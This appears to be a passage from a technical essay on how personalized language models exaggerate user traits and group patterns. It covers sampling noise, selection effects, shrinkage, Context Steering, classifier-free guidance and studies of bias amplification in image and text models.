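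*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) checks user profiles more directly, using a benchmark called MirageBench to test twelve language models. Each model received three facts about an invented user and tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the user's apartment. A separate model judged every claim about the user. Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of claims went beyond what the three facts supported. On average, 31% of all claims had no basis and about 10% relied on a stereotype. The benchmark checks whether there is evidence for a claim, so it can catch an invented taste for westerns. It isn't designed to measure whether a model has exaggerated a real taste for comedy from 30% to 60%.

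### What a verbal summary leaves out

Phrases like "likes comedy more than most" and "more critical than others" give the direction of a difference but not its size. They also leave out the base rate, which is how common the trait is in the reference group. If 30% of a typical customer's reviews are negative, someone has to complain fairly often to be "more critical than others", but if the figure is 2%, one negative review in twenty is enough.

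DPL loses this information in stages. The instructions for step 3 cover differences but not frequencies, so the first description already lacks numbers. The summary can then lose the comparison as well. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, the model compared a customer's concise film review with four others, most of them longer or more detailed. The final profile describes the customer's reviews only as "brief". It also lists realism as something the customer values, and the generated review of *The Batman* praises the film's "more realistic tone". The profile doesn't show how many of the customer's reviews mention realism, or whether other people mention it just as often.

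The prompt still includes the customer's eight reviews, so the model could in principle check them. But eight reviews might not reveal much about the customer's habits, even if the model counted perfectly.

### How luck produces a distinctive trait

Suppose a customer is average in every respect. A system checks 20 of the customer's texts for 200 traits, such as making jokes, complaining about the price or mentioning children. For simplicity, assume each trait has a 30% chance of appearing in any text, whoever writes it, independently of the other traits.

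On average, a trait will appear in six of the 20 texts, but the count will vary by luck. The standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.10,

or about 10 percentage points. If the system had chosen a single trait in advance, the chance of finding it in 12 or more texts would be about 0.5%. But it looks at 200 traits, and 200 × 0.5% is 1, so it should expect about one trait to reach 60% by luck alone.

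A bell curve gives a similar answer. The highest of 200 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.75 standard errors above the middle. The customer's most distinctive trait will therefore appear in roughly

30% + 2.75 × 10.2% ≈ 58%

of the texts. (An exact calculation with whole numbers of texts gives just under 60%.) The trait looks nearly twice as common in this customer as in everyone else, a likelihood ratio of 1.9, although there is no real difference. About ten of the 200 traits will appear in at least half of the texts. A profile headed "ten things that set this customer apart" could consist entirely of accidents.

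Checking the profile against the same texts won't expose the problem, because the trait does appear in 58% of them. A validation step like DRP's can remove differences the model misread or made up, but it can remove a chance difference like this one only if it has new texts, where the trait would fall back to about 30%.

The numbers in the example are illustrative. Real traits overlap, since someone who complains about the price may also complain about delivery, so there are fewer independent chances for an accidental difference. But a language model that can comment on any trait isn't limited to 200. With 2,000 independent traits, the most distinctive would reach about 65%. Because DRP chooses its own dimensions, it may therefore find more real differences and more accidental ones. DPL and DEP also work with at most eight reviews at a time, and with eight the standard error would be 16 points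 instead of 10.

Each system has to predict a review that it hasn't seen. A profile made only of accidents shouldn't help with that, so the consistent gains in test scores suggest that the profiles contain some real information. But the gains are averages, so we can't use them to tell which lines of a particular profile are accidental. One of Qiu and colleagues' smaller experiments shows how misleading scarce evidence can be. When DPL had a single past review to work from, the language-model judge gave its film reviews 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than the 0.54 for reviews written with no information about the customer. With eight past reviews, DPL scored 0.62. A model that saw one past review without any comparison also did badly, so the problem is more likely to be reliance on one example than contrast.

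An accidental trait does more damage if the system applies it everywhere. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tested whether language models could ignore a stored preference that was irrelevant to the request. People managed it 86% of the time in one version of the task, while the models managed it 6% to 38% of the time. In one case, a user asked for a present for a cat, and their stored preferences pushed the model's answer towards party words such as "reunion" and "lively".

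### Selection also inflates real differences

Now suppose the customer does have a distinctive habit and jokes in 40% of texts, compared with 30% for everyone else. The system again has 20 texts, but it mentions a trait only if it appears in at least ten of them. Jokes meet that threshold about a quarter of the time. When they do, they appear in 54% of the texts on average, so the system measures a difference of 24 points when the real one is 10. The profile gets the direction right but exaggerates the difference by a factor of 2.4, even though no step in the process scales it up.

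Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, studied this effect in scientific research, where a result often gets attention only if it is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce one so large. In small, noisy studies, a modest real effect can pass that test only when luck makes it look bigger. Gelman and Carlin call the factor by which a study might overestimate an effect the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error.

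The ratio depends on statistical power, the chance that a study will detect the effect. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) calculates that at 13% power, an effect that reaches significance will look about 2.9 times too large on average. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) attributes the exaggeration to selective attention to some of the results. Sampling and significance tests alone don't create it. A system that reported all 200 traits, with their frequencies, would be wrong about many of them, but it would overestimate about as often as it underestimated.

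*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these statistics don't help researchers design studies or interpret their results. Even if that is right, the inflation in the joke example remains, because it follows from the arithmetic.

In learning by contrast, this selection effect is a separate source of exaggeration from the one in Bordalo and colleagues' model of memory. In their model, people overweight distinctive types even when they have seen the whole population, so more data wouldn't help, whereas the selection effect shrinks as the texts accumulate. The two can also compound. If a customer's true rate is 30% and an observer with θ = 1 in that model starts from the accidental 58%, the observer will believe the share is 82%.

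### Shrinkage as the remedy

The standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate about one person towards the population average, more strongly the less data there is. A simple version is

estimate = (n × observed rate + m × population rate) / (n + m).

Here n is the number of texts from the customer, and m is the weight of the prior, meaning what the system assumes before it reads any of them. With m = 40, the system behaves as if it had already read 40 texts by this customer in which every trait appeared at the average rate. For the accidental trait,

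(20 × 58% + 40 × 30%) / 60 ≈ 39%.

An apparent excess of 28 points shrinks to 9. The film fan from the earlier sections had three comedies among ten films, on a service where the average is 20%. The estimate for that fan would be (3 + 8) / 50 = 22% instead of 30%.

The size of m should come from data on how much people really differ. A prior equivalent to 40 texts is appropriate if customers' true rates for a trait have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If they differed twice as much, the prior should be equivalent to only about ten texts, and the estimate would be 49%. If all customers had the same true rate, the estimate should stay at 30% however much data there was about one customer.

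The 39% estimate is still too high for the customer in the example because the prior assumes that customers differ somewhat, and this one happens to be exactly average. If customers vary as much as the prior assumes, these errors balance out over many customers and traits, and traits that appear in 58% of 20 texts will have an average true rate of about 39%. This holds even when the system looks only at the most distinctive traits, so it needs no separate correction for having searched through 200 traits to find them.

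The results depend on that assumption, called the prior. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), a paper on online experiments, finds that a well-fitted prior automatically corrects part of the exaggeration and shrinks noisier results more. A badly fitted prior can leave most of the exaggeration in place, or add to it if the prior is too high.

In a classic demonstration, Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, took the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 turns at bat in the 1970 season. To predict each player's average for the rest of the season, they moved his early average towards the average of all 18, a method called shrinkage. In this and two other applications, they found that shrinkage produced less than half the mean squared error (the average of the squared mistakes) of using the observed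 figures unadjusted.

### The cost to unusual users

Shrinkage reduces the total error over a group of people, but it doesn't improve the estimate for every one of them, because it pulls unusual users towards the average along with everyone else. The table compares two traits: the one out of 200 that chance inflates most for the average customer, and one that another customer actually shows in 60% of texts. Both estimates use a population rate of 30% and a prior with the weight of 40 texts.

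| Texts available | Average customer's luckiest trait, as observed | The same trait after shrinkage | Another customer's real 60% trait after shrinkage, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% | 39% | 40% |
| 80 | 44% | 39% | 50% |
| 320 | 37% | 36% | 57% |

With 20 texts, the method can't distinguish the accident from the real trait. Both appear in nearly 60% of the texts, so they get almost the same estimate. A system that shrinks its estimates will rarely turn the average customer into a caricature, but it will understate an unusual customer's habits until it has far more than 20 texts. Customers with distinctive tastes are harmed most by this, and they are also the people for whom DPL and DEP showed the largest improvements over impersonal reviews.

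Shrinkage also needs numbers. DPL and DRP store phrases, and there is no obvious way to move "more critical than others" two-thirds of the way back to the average. A system could leave the phrase out when the evidence is weak, which amounts to shrinking all the way to the average. *CoPersona* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar. It divides a user's history into facets such as tone and choice of genre, and a language model labels the evidence for each as none, weak, moderate or strong. Where there is little or no evidence, the system typically uses a neutral placeholder instead of a description. The idea is that a trait missing from the history may not have had a chance to appear.

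Zhang and colleagues then fill the gaps with information from other users who behave similarly. This resembles shrinkage towards a smaller group instead of the whole population. It can reduce the disadvantage to unusual users if the system finds others who are unusual in the same way. But if a system shrinks its estimates towards the average for the user's age, sex or nationality, a user with little history will start out with almost exactly the group's profile.

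## What happens when a system amplifies the difference as it writes?

Shrinkage pulls a system's estimate of a user towards the average. Context Steering, He and colleagues' method for generating text, does the opposite. At every word, it moves the reply further from the one the model would have written for a stranger. In DPL and DRP, the language model determines how much weight to give a phrase like "likes comedy more than most". Context Steering sets that weight with a number, λ, so the amount of exaggeration can be calculated.

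### Two earlier techniques

Contrastive decoding, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, runs two language models side by side, a strong "expert" and a weaker "amateur". It favours words that are much more probable under the expert than under the amateur. According to He and colleagues, this improves the text by removing the expert's "amateur tendencies".

Classifier-free guidance applies a similar idea to pictures. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worked with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. They trained one network to do this both with a label, such as "malamute", and without one, by deleting the label from a random share of the training examples. To draw a malamute, the network makes both predictions at each step, and the program combines them as

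(1 + w) × prediction with the label − w × prediction without it.

At w = 0, the network draws an ordinary malamute. As w rises, the picture moves away from what the network would draw with no label and towards whatever distinguishes malamutes from everything else.

### How Context Steering chooses a word

He and colleagues use the same combination for text. Suppose a user writes "I am a toddler" and asks for an explanation of Newton's second law. For each word of the reply, the program does the following:

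1. It runs the model on the user's sentence, the question and the reply so far, which gives a score for every possible next word.
2. It runs the same model again without the user's sentence.
3. It multiplies the first set of scores by 1 + λ and subtracts λ times the second set.
4. It turns the result into probabilities and picks a word.

At λ = 0, only the first run affects the reply, so the model responds as it normally would to a prompt containing the sentence. At λ = −1, only the second run affects the reply, so the sentence has no effect.

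The link with the stereotype formula of Bordalo and colleagues takes two lines of algebra. Write p(x|C) for the probability of word x with the user's context C, and p(x) for its probability without it. A model's scores are the logarithms of these probabilities, apart from a constant that is the same for every word and so cancels out. The combined score is

(1 + λ) log p(x|C) − λ log p(x) = log p(x|C) + λ log [p(x|C) / p(x)].

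Undoing the logarithm gives

new probability of x ∝ p(x|C) × [p(x|C) / p(x)]^λ.

This is the stereotype formula with θ = λ, using the reply to this user as the target and the reply to a stranger as the reference group. Ho and Salimans give a formula of the same form for images, but caution that a trained network need not follow it exactly. The match is only in the arithmetic and isn't evidence that language models work like human memory.

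He et al. print a slightly different formula, p(x) × [p(x|C) / p(x)]^λ. At λ = 0 this gives the reply to a stranger, which contradicts their own definition, so the exponent should be 1 + λ. The printed version does fit a variant in their appendix that combines several contexts and counts λ from a different starting point. Anyone who relied on the printed formula would wrongly think that λ = 1 adds no exaggeration.

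The formula describes the choice of a single word, and its effect on a whole reply is harder to predict. Both runs of the model read the reply so far, so once it mentions comedy, both become more likely to mention it again, and the difference between them may shrink. The examples below therefore treat a trait as if the model settled it in one choice.

### How much a given λ exaggerates

Suppose 17% of a group has some trait, compared with 13% of people in general, and the model's estimates of both figures are correct. At λ = 1, the trait gets a weight of 0.17 × (0.17/0.13) = 0.222 and its absence gets 0.83 × (0.83/0.87) = 0.792, so the model shows the trait 22% of the time. At λ = 3, it shows the trait 35% of the time, which is 22 percentage points above the general rate, whereas the real difference is 4 points.

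Each extra unit of λ multiplies the odds of the trait by the same factor, here about 1.37, so the exaggeration compounds. Brennan's caricature program instead adds a fixed multiple of the difference, which would bring the trait to only 29% at k = 3. For the film fan, who watches 30% comedies against an average of 20%, the share of comedies would reach 68% at λ = 3.

When a trait on a scale follows bell curves with equal standard deviations, amplification multiplies the target's distance from the reference average by 1 + λ and leaves the spread unchanged, as in the economists' model. The gap between two groups grows by the same factor if the system compares both with a common reference instead of with each other. With a reference centred on 50, the two groups that rate a policy 45 and 55 on average, each with a standard deviation of 15, move to averages of 40 and 60 at λ = 1, and 30 and 70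 at λ = 3. The share of the variation in ratings explained by group membership rises from 10% to 31% at λ = 1 and 64% at λ = 3, although the members of each group differ from one another as much as before.

The result changes if the target and the reference aren't equally varied. In the table, the target's true average is 55 and the reference's is 50.

| Standard deviations | Target at λ = 0 | Target at λ = 1 | Target at λ = 3 |
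|---|---|---|---|
| Both 15 | average 55, s.d. 15 | average 60, s.d. 15 | average 70, s.d. 15 |
| Target 15, reference 20 | average 55, s.d. 15 | average 57, s.d. 13 | average 59, s.d. 10 |
| Target 20, reference 15 | average 55, s.d. 20 | average 95, s.d. 42 | no valid curve |

When the target is less varied than the reference, amplification moves the target's average only a little but makes its members more alike. In the second row, the distance from the reference never exceeds about 2.3 times its true size, however large λ gets, while the spread shrinks towards zero. This case is probably common, since a description such as "I am a toddler" usually narrows the range of suitable replies.

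When the target is more varied than the reference, extreme values are much more common in it, and the formula increases their weight further. In the third row, when λ is above about 1.3, the weights grow without limit towards the ends of the scale and no bell curve fits them. A language model chooses from a finite list of words, so it would still produce an answer, but on a scale from 0 to 100 that answer would nearly always be close to 100.

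The same value of λ can therefore inflate a gap, reduce the variety within a group, or push answers to an extreme, depending on the trait.

### What the replies look like

In the toddler's physics lesson, which He and colleagues ran on Llama 2, an open model from 2023, the text changes as λ rises. At λ = −1, which switches off the user's sentence, the reply gives the equation F = ma and an example with two cars. At λ = 0, it compares the law to a secret code and talks about pushing a toy car, which is a reasonable way to talk to a small child. At λ = 1, the model adds stage directions in which it bounces the child up and down. At λ = 3, it calls the user "you little TODDLER you", and the only physics left is the remark that the law is like running around and playing.

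In another example, He and colleagues gave the model either "I am a white person interested in science" or "I am a black person interested in science" and asked about the same law. At λ = 0 both users got an ordinary explanation. At λ = 3 the white user got a short lecture on the irrelevance of race, followed by a standard example with a toy car. The black user got an imagined scenario in which a police officer tried to stop them in the street, with the officer's force calculated as 350 newtons. The paper describes this output as potentially harmful. This is only one pair of examples, but it shows that amplification can bring out an association barely visible in the model's normal replies.

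The method amplifies the effect of whatever sentence is added, including one about fairness. With the sentence "All people should be treated equally regardless of age", a higher λ made two other models better at recognising when a question didn't contain enough information to answer, and reduced their bias in most subjects. But when the question did contain the answer, adding such a sentence made the models less accurate.

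At λ = 4 and above, the text often breaks down. In the paper's samples, words run together and fragments of other languages appear. This may happen because the formula can give a very improbable word more weight than a sensible one. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.01% with the user's sentence and 0.001% without it. Its likelihood ratio is 10, so at λ = 4 its weight is 0.0001 × 10⁴ = 1, twice the weight of a sensible word with a probability of 50% in both runs. Contrastive decoding uses a plausibility cutoff to exclude such improbable words.

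### What the raters judged

The main evidence that Context Steering personalizes text is the study with 15 raters. Each rater read the same 70 replies, one for each of 14 pairings of a film with a favourite genre at five values of λ from −1 to 3. They scored each reply from 1 (not personalized) to 5 (personalized). The rank correlation between λ and the score was .67, where 1 would mean that a higher λ always went with a higher score.

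Under the instructions, raters didn't have to consider whether a reply was correct, "only if they are personalized". The example of good personalization was a reply that found self-fulfilling prophecies and attachment theory in *Harry Potter* for a fan of psychology films. The study also paired tastes with films at random, so there was no real fan whose wishes a reply had to meet, and a caricature could score well.

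He and colleagues also ran one test against real people's writing. The model had to paraphrase a tweet in the style of a user whose past tweets it had read (24 of them in the printed example), and software measured how closely the result matched the tweet the user actually wrote. The ROUGE-1 score was 0.39 at λ = 0. It rose to 0.42 at λ = −0.5, where the past tweets had less influence than in an ordinary prompt, and fell to 0.36 at λ = 0.2, below the 0.40 the model scored when it ignored the past tweets. He and colleagues attribute this to most of the old tweets being irrelevant to the new one. Even so, a small amount of amplification made the text less like the real user's, whereas in the film study more amplification always appeared to improve personalization.

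### When amplification brings a reply closer to the user

Amplification can make the output more accurate, because the formula exaggerates the model's own estimate of the user, which may understate how the user differs from other people. Suppose the model reads the film fan's history but still behaves as if the fan watched 24% comedies instead of 30%. A λ of about 1.3 would then bring the share to 30%, and only a higher value would overshoot. Several later methods match users' real writing better with some contrast, which suggests that models often underuse the information in ordinary prompts.

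CoPe, the method in Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, compares two trained models. One has learned the task, such as writing headlines, from other users' texts. The other has also learned from the target user's texts. At each word, CoPe picks the candidate with the highest value of

log p(x | user's model) − α log p(x | general model).

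The reference here is much closer to "everyone else" than a reply to a stranger is. Across five writing tasks, CoPe scored an average of 10.57% higher than the general model on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It scored 5.67% higher than a model trained on the user's texts without any contrast.

Part of that second gain comes from extra training that teaches the model to prefer the user's real text to a generic one. When Bu and colleagues added only the contrast during writing, the score rose from 0.218 to 0.232 on scientific abstracts and from 0.181 to 0.183 on headlines.

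The CoPe experiments used α = 0.1 for long texts and 0.3 for short ones. These values aren't on the same scale as λ, but they can be converted because CoPe always takes the top-scoring word, so only the ranking of words matters. An α of 0.3 ranks words as Context Steering would with λ = 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43, and an α of 0.1 corresponds to λ ≈ 0.11. Both are far below the λ = 3 that raters found most personalized.

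In one of the paper's examples, a user's headline about a photography series ended with "(PHOTOS)". CoPe's version did too, but the versions from the two models without contrast did not. To find out whether CoPe exaggerates this habit, someone would have to compare how often the user's real headlines and CoPe's headlines end that way.

*CoSteer* (2026) adapts the idea to privacy. A small model on the user's own device reads the user's history, while a large model on a remote server sees only the question. The device runs the small model with and without the history and uses the difference to adjust the large model's word probabilities. In the simplest version, the formula is

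p(x) from the large model × [small model's p(x|C) / small model's p(x)]^k.

This method starts from the large model's reply to a stranger. An exponent of k = 1 therefore adds the difference measured with the small model at its full size, and only a larger k amplifies it. The full version repeats the adjustment, with a penalty for moving too far from the large model's own reply.

With a 32-billion-parameter model on the server and a 7-billion-parameter one on the device, the ROUGE-L score for abstracts rose from 0.210 to 0.260. The large model scored only 0.235 when it read the history itself. When the same paper tested Context Steering on a small model alone, amplification raised ROUGE-1 from 0.398 to 0.415 on abstracts and from 0.231 to 0.266 on product reviews, the opposite of the result for tweets. These tests used the five most relevant past texts as the history, so there was probably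 less irrelevant material to amplify.

More personal replies weren't always better overall. With *CoSteer*, GPT-4o's average score for personalization rose from 7.13 to 7.73 in one pair of Llama models, but its score for overall quality fell from 7.69 to 7.29. Both scores rose in the other four pairs.

Another method uses the model itself, with some parts removed, as the reference. In *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, whose removal made a user's real text less probable. They then multiplied the full model's scores by 1 + γ and subtracted γ times the scores of the model without those heads. When people compared headlines, they judged that this method fitted the user's profile better in 40% of cases, against 34% for an older technique that contrasts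 replies with and without context. On titles for academic papers, however, it scored below all three rival methods with each of the three models tested. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may "overemphasize narrow profile patterns" when a profile is noisy or unrepresentative.

### Contrasting one user's history with other people's

*Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly compares the user with other real people. Its system, FleetPilot, takes one of the user's past requests and the recorded response. The model reads this pair twice, once after related material from the user's own history and once after material from other users' histories. Because the pair is the same both times, any difference in the model's internal activity must come from the histories. The system averages that activity over the words of the response in each run, subtracts one average from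 the other, and stores the result as a steering vector, a list of numbers that it can later add to the model's activity.

For each new request, FleetPilot finds the stored vectors from the most similar past requests, averages them, and adds the average to the model's internal activity as it writes. The prompt also contains some of the user's past texts, so the vector pushes the model further in a direction the prompt already pushes it. A positive λ has a similar effect, but the stereotype formula doesn't apply exactly because FleetPilot changes internal activity instead of word probabilities.

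On news headlines, FleetPilot scored 0.182 in ROUGE-1, compared with 0.178 for the best rival method and 0.167 for the best result from only putting past examples in the prompt. On abstracts, the scores were 0.399, 0.395 and 0.377, respectively. Du and colleagues tried strengths between 0.6 and 1.4 and recommend keeping the main strength at or below 1.1, so this method also works best with moderate amplification.

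A vector may capture more than the user's preferences, because the two histories can also differ in topic, length and factual content. The paper does not claim that every vector isolates a preference. If someone often writes about earthquakes, the vector could push the model towards that subject instead of the person's way of writing about it. The score for abstracts also changed little with more history, from 0.392 with about six past records per user to 0.397 with about 59. Six records are too few to separate a user's real habits from accidents, so some of the benefit may come from subject matter or format, though a few records may be enough to learn a style.

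### Stronger guidance makes images less varied

Researchers have studied the loss of variety much more closely in images than in text. Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 pictures for each of many values of w and measured their Inception score and FID. The Inception score is high when a separate program can easily identify what each picture shows. FID measures how far the whole collection differs from real photographs, including in its variety, so lower is better.

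For small images, raising w from 0 to 4 increased the Inception score from 54 to 260. FID first improved from 1.8 to 1.55 at w = 0.1, then worsened to 26. As with caricatures, the images became far easier to recognise but, as a collection, far less like real ones. Ho and Salimans also plotted three artificial classes of data. As guidance increased, each class moved away from the others and shrank into a smaller region, as in the second row of the table above. They warn that the loss of variety could do harm where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

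*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) explains how the variety disappears. It considers a label that covers several kinds of image, some more common than others. Early in the process, when the picture is still mostly noise, strong guidance pulls every picture towards the average for the label, so few end up as one of the rarer kinds, though the model can still draw them. Late in the process, it removes differences of detail among pictures of the same kind.

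Their experiments support both parts. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance at the start produced mostly rooms with large windows and cool colours, while weak guidance produced more varied rooms. To test the late stage, they made small random changes to half-finished pictures of a city. With strong guidance from then on, the finished pictures differed from one another only about a quarter as much as with weak guidance. Each of these results comes from a single prompt. In a broader test, the diversity score rose slightly before it fell as guidance increased, so variety may not decline steadily. Jin and colleagues found that guidance that is weak at the start, strong in the middle and weak at the end preserves more variety.

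If text behaves the same way, a model that amplifies "I am a nurse" would lose the less typical nurses first. The evidence on this is thin. He and colleagues found that the diversity of generated text stayed roughly stable as λ rose from 0 to 1, but they measured diversity by how often a text repeats its own phrases. A reply can avoid repeating itself and still be nearly identical to the replies every other nurse receives. A better test would generate many replies from the same description at each of several values of λ and measure how much the replies at each value differ.

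## Do models exaggerate group patterns even when nobody asks them to contrast?

Setting λ to 0 removes the deliberate exaggeration, but a model can still link a trait to a group more strongly than its training data does. Researchers call this bias amplification. It is measured against the training data instead of the real population, so a model with no bias amplification can still repeat exaggerations already in the data.

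### Picking the likelier answer

Suppose 70% of the cooks in a program's training pictures are women, and the program has to label the gender of cooks it can't see clearly. If it always gives the more likely answer, it will label 100% of them women. If it samples, choosing each answer at random in proportion to its probability, it will label about 70% of them women.

If 70% of the cooks in a set of pictures are women, a developer who wants accurate labels has a good reason to make the program always guess "woman". That is right 70% of the time, while guessing "woman" at random 70% of the time is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The distortion appears only when someone counts the labels, and it is smaller when the evidence is better. If half the pictures show the cook's gender clearly and the program guesses "woman" on the rest, 85% of its labels will be "woman" instead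 of 100%.

A setting called the temperature, T, lets a language model work anywhere between the two rules by raising the odds of each option to the power 1/T. At T = 1, the model picks each word in proportion to its probability. Near T = 0, it always picks the likeliest word (greedy decoding). At T = 0.5, an option with a 70% chance comes up 84% of the time.

### The first measurements, in image labelling

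The best-known example comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a program to label photographs with an activity and the people and things involved in it. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training photographs and 84% of the cooks in the program's labels for new ones. (The abstract gives 33% and 68% for the same example because it reports the gap between women's and men's shares.)

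For each activity, Zhao and colleagues measured how much the majority gender's share of people rose from the training pictures to the program's labels. The average rise was 5 percentage points across 212 activities, and 3.6 points across 66 kinds of object in a second set of photographs. Fewer than half of the activities showed any increase, but the share of men among people serving fell from 40% to 12%.

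Their correction changed how the program chose its labels, without changing the trained model. It required the ratio of men to women for each activity, across the whole batch of pictures, to stay within 5 points of the training ratio. The program labelled every picture, penalised the combinations that broke the limit, and labelled the pictures again, up to 100 times. This cut average amplification on the test pictures by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. It didn't always reach the target. Men's share of the cooks, for example, rose only from 16% to 20%, compared with 33% in the training data.

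*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) showed that this measure combines two different errors. In the object photographs, men were 70% of the people pictured with keyboards, but 83% in the program's predictions. The program could have predicted a keyboard because the picture showed a man, or predicted a man because the picture showed a keyboard. When the two errors were measured separately, the program turned out to report too few keyboards in pictures of men, so the fault was in its predictions of gender. An assistant that already knows a user's gender and predicts the user's interests can make only the first kind of error.

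The measure also ignored how common each group was. It counted ovens as a male object because men were 56% of the people pictured with them. But men were about 70% of all the people in the pictures, so a picture of a man was only about half as likely to include an oven as a picture of a woman. The measure should have used this likelihood ratio.

Wang and Russakovsky then made a much simpler correction. The program labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true figure was 71.2%, so they adjusted the cut-off for answering "man" until the overall shares matched. Amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001, compared with 0.021 after the 2017 correction. This suggests most of the measured effect arose when the program turned probabilities into answers, as in the example of the cooks.

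A model can also learn too strong a link in the first place. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) studied when this happens, using small pictures in which they controlled every correlation. They randomly labelled each kind of object "positive" or "negative", then inverted more of the negative pictures than the positive ones. Whether a picture was inverted stood for its group, and its label stood for the trait.

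The classifiers overstated the link most strongly early in training. Networks with too little capacity overstated it most, medium-sized ones least, and the largest somewhat more than the medium-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a network first uses whatever signal is easiest to read, which here was inversion. When they instead made the trait easy to see and the group hard to see, the classifiers understated the link early in training.

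The study didn't test language models, but if this carries over to them, it could encourage over-determination. Reading a label such as "a nurse" in a prompt is easier than inferring a person's tastes from a long history.

### How much of the amplification is a mismatch?

A model that samples in proportion to its training data should roughly reproduce the patterns in that data, so it was puzzling that image generators seemed to amplify them as well. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) investigated this in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, using Stable Diffusion, a generator whose training pictures and captions are public. They generated pictures of people in 62 occupations and compared them with training pictures whose captions mentioned the same occupation. For each occupation, they measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even split between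 men and women than the training pictures were. They left out occupations in which the majority gender differed between the two sets.

At first, the generated pictures were 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training pictures. But the prompts and the training captions were not comparable. A prompt such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't mention gender, while about 60% of the training captions did. Caption writers also mentioned gender more often when it was unusual for the job. For mechanics, captions stated the gender for 68% of the pictures of women and 30% of the pictures of men.

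This changes the result for engineers. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, which looks like strong amplification. But among training pictures whose captions didn't state a gender, women were also 10%. Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison progressively fairer:

| What they compared | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Short prompts with all captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
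| Short prompts with captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Short prompts with the most similarly worded captions | 6.76 |
| Short prompts with captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| Training captions reused as prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, using only captions that don't state a gender | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure slightly understates the remaining exaggeration, because when a caption states the gender, the generated image nearly always matches it. The 2.05 figure is a better estimate for captions that don't state the gender. Both are small but statistically distinguishable from zero. Guidance, the technique that makes generated images more typical of their labels, may contribute to this remaining exaggeration.

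Users who ask for an engineer still get a woman only 10% of the time, though women made up 25% of the engineers in the generator's training pictures. The study's explanation is that the generator learned fairly accurately how people use the word "engineer" on its own. People supplied the contrast when they wrote "female mechanic" because a woman was unexpected, which left the plain word "mechanic" mostly for men.

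### Language models

The choice of baseline matters for text too. Wang and Russakovsky had a small language model fill in pronouns for various occupations. Its answers amplified gender differences when compared with an equal split between men and women, but not when compared with American employment figures.

Early findings on greedy decoding also conflicted. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) reported less bias with greedy decoding than with sampling on several measures, but *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) reported much higher bias ratios with greedy decoding in GPT-2.

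In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test by comparing the text a model writes with the model's own probabilities. They studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. By default, one of these models, LLaDA, draws a word for every blank but keeps only the draws with the highest probabilities. If it draws "she" where "he" is likelier, it will often discard the word and draw again. Che and colleagues estimate that this selection multiplies the odds of the likelier word by about 2.3, which is enough to cut the other word's chance from 40% to 22%.

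Across stories about 60 occupations, the default method multiplied the log-odds of a female main character by about 1.8, whereas exact sampling would leave them unchanged. If nothing else shifted, a 70% chance would become 82%. The test's low temperature of 0.5 probably accounts for much of this exaggeration. When the researchers used a rule that ignored which word the model had drawn, the multiplier fell by only 0.28.

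In stories about managers, the model put the probability of a woman at 66%, but only 21% of the stories had one. Favouring the likelier option can't explain this, because it would have produced mostly women. Che and colleagues found that the model first fills in the words it is most confident about, and that these make a male character more likely before the first pronoun appears. The share of men also rose when the model filled in more words at once, from 55% with one word per step to 80% with four for occupations it treated as balanced.

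Most chat assistants write one word after another instead. In the same study, Qwen2.5, one such model, wrote about women in 79% of stories when it sampled words in proportion to their probability and in 82% with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding produces the same story every time for the same prompt, so the share of women for any one prompt is either 0% or 100%. The average over many occupations can therefore stay almost the same while the variety within each one disappears.

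Researchers need access to a model's training data to find out whether it has exaggerated a group pattern. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared the training data of OLMo, an open language model, with the text it wrote. In a sample of the training data, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Women were slightly rarer still in the text the base model wrote. Later training to follow instructions raised their share, but the stereotyped pattern across occupations remained.

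Thaler and colleagues measured the average change in women's share, which shows a general shift towards men, not a wider gap between nurses and engineers. Their prompts also didn't specify gender, while the training text includes sentences that state it for various reasons, so some of the small difference could come from the same kind of mismatch as in the image study.

In a newer version of the model, the shift went the other way. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 write about people in 15 occupations after each stage of its training. After the first stage following the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's. They rose to 2.77 times after the second stage and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model made a character a woman half the time, the final model would do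 so about 76% of the time.

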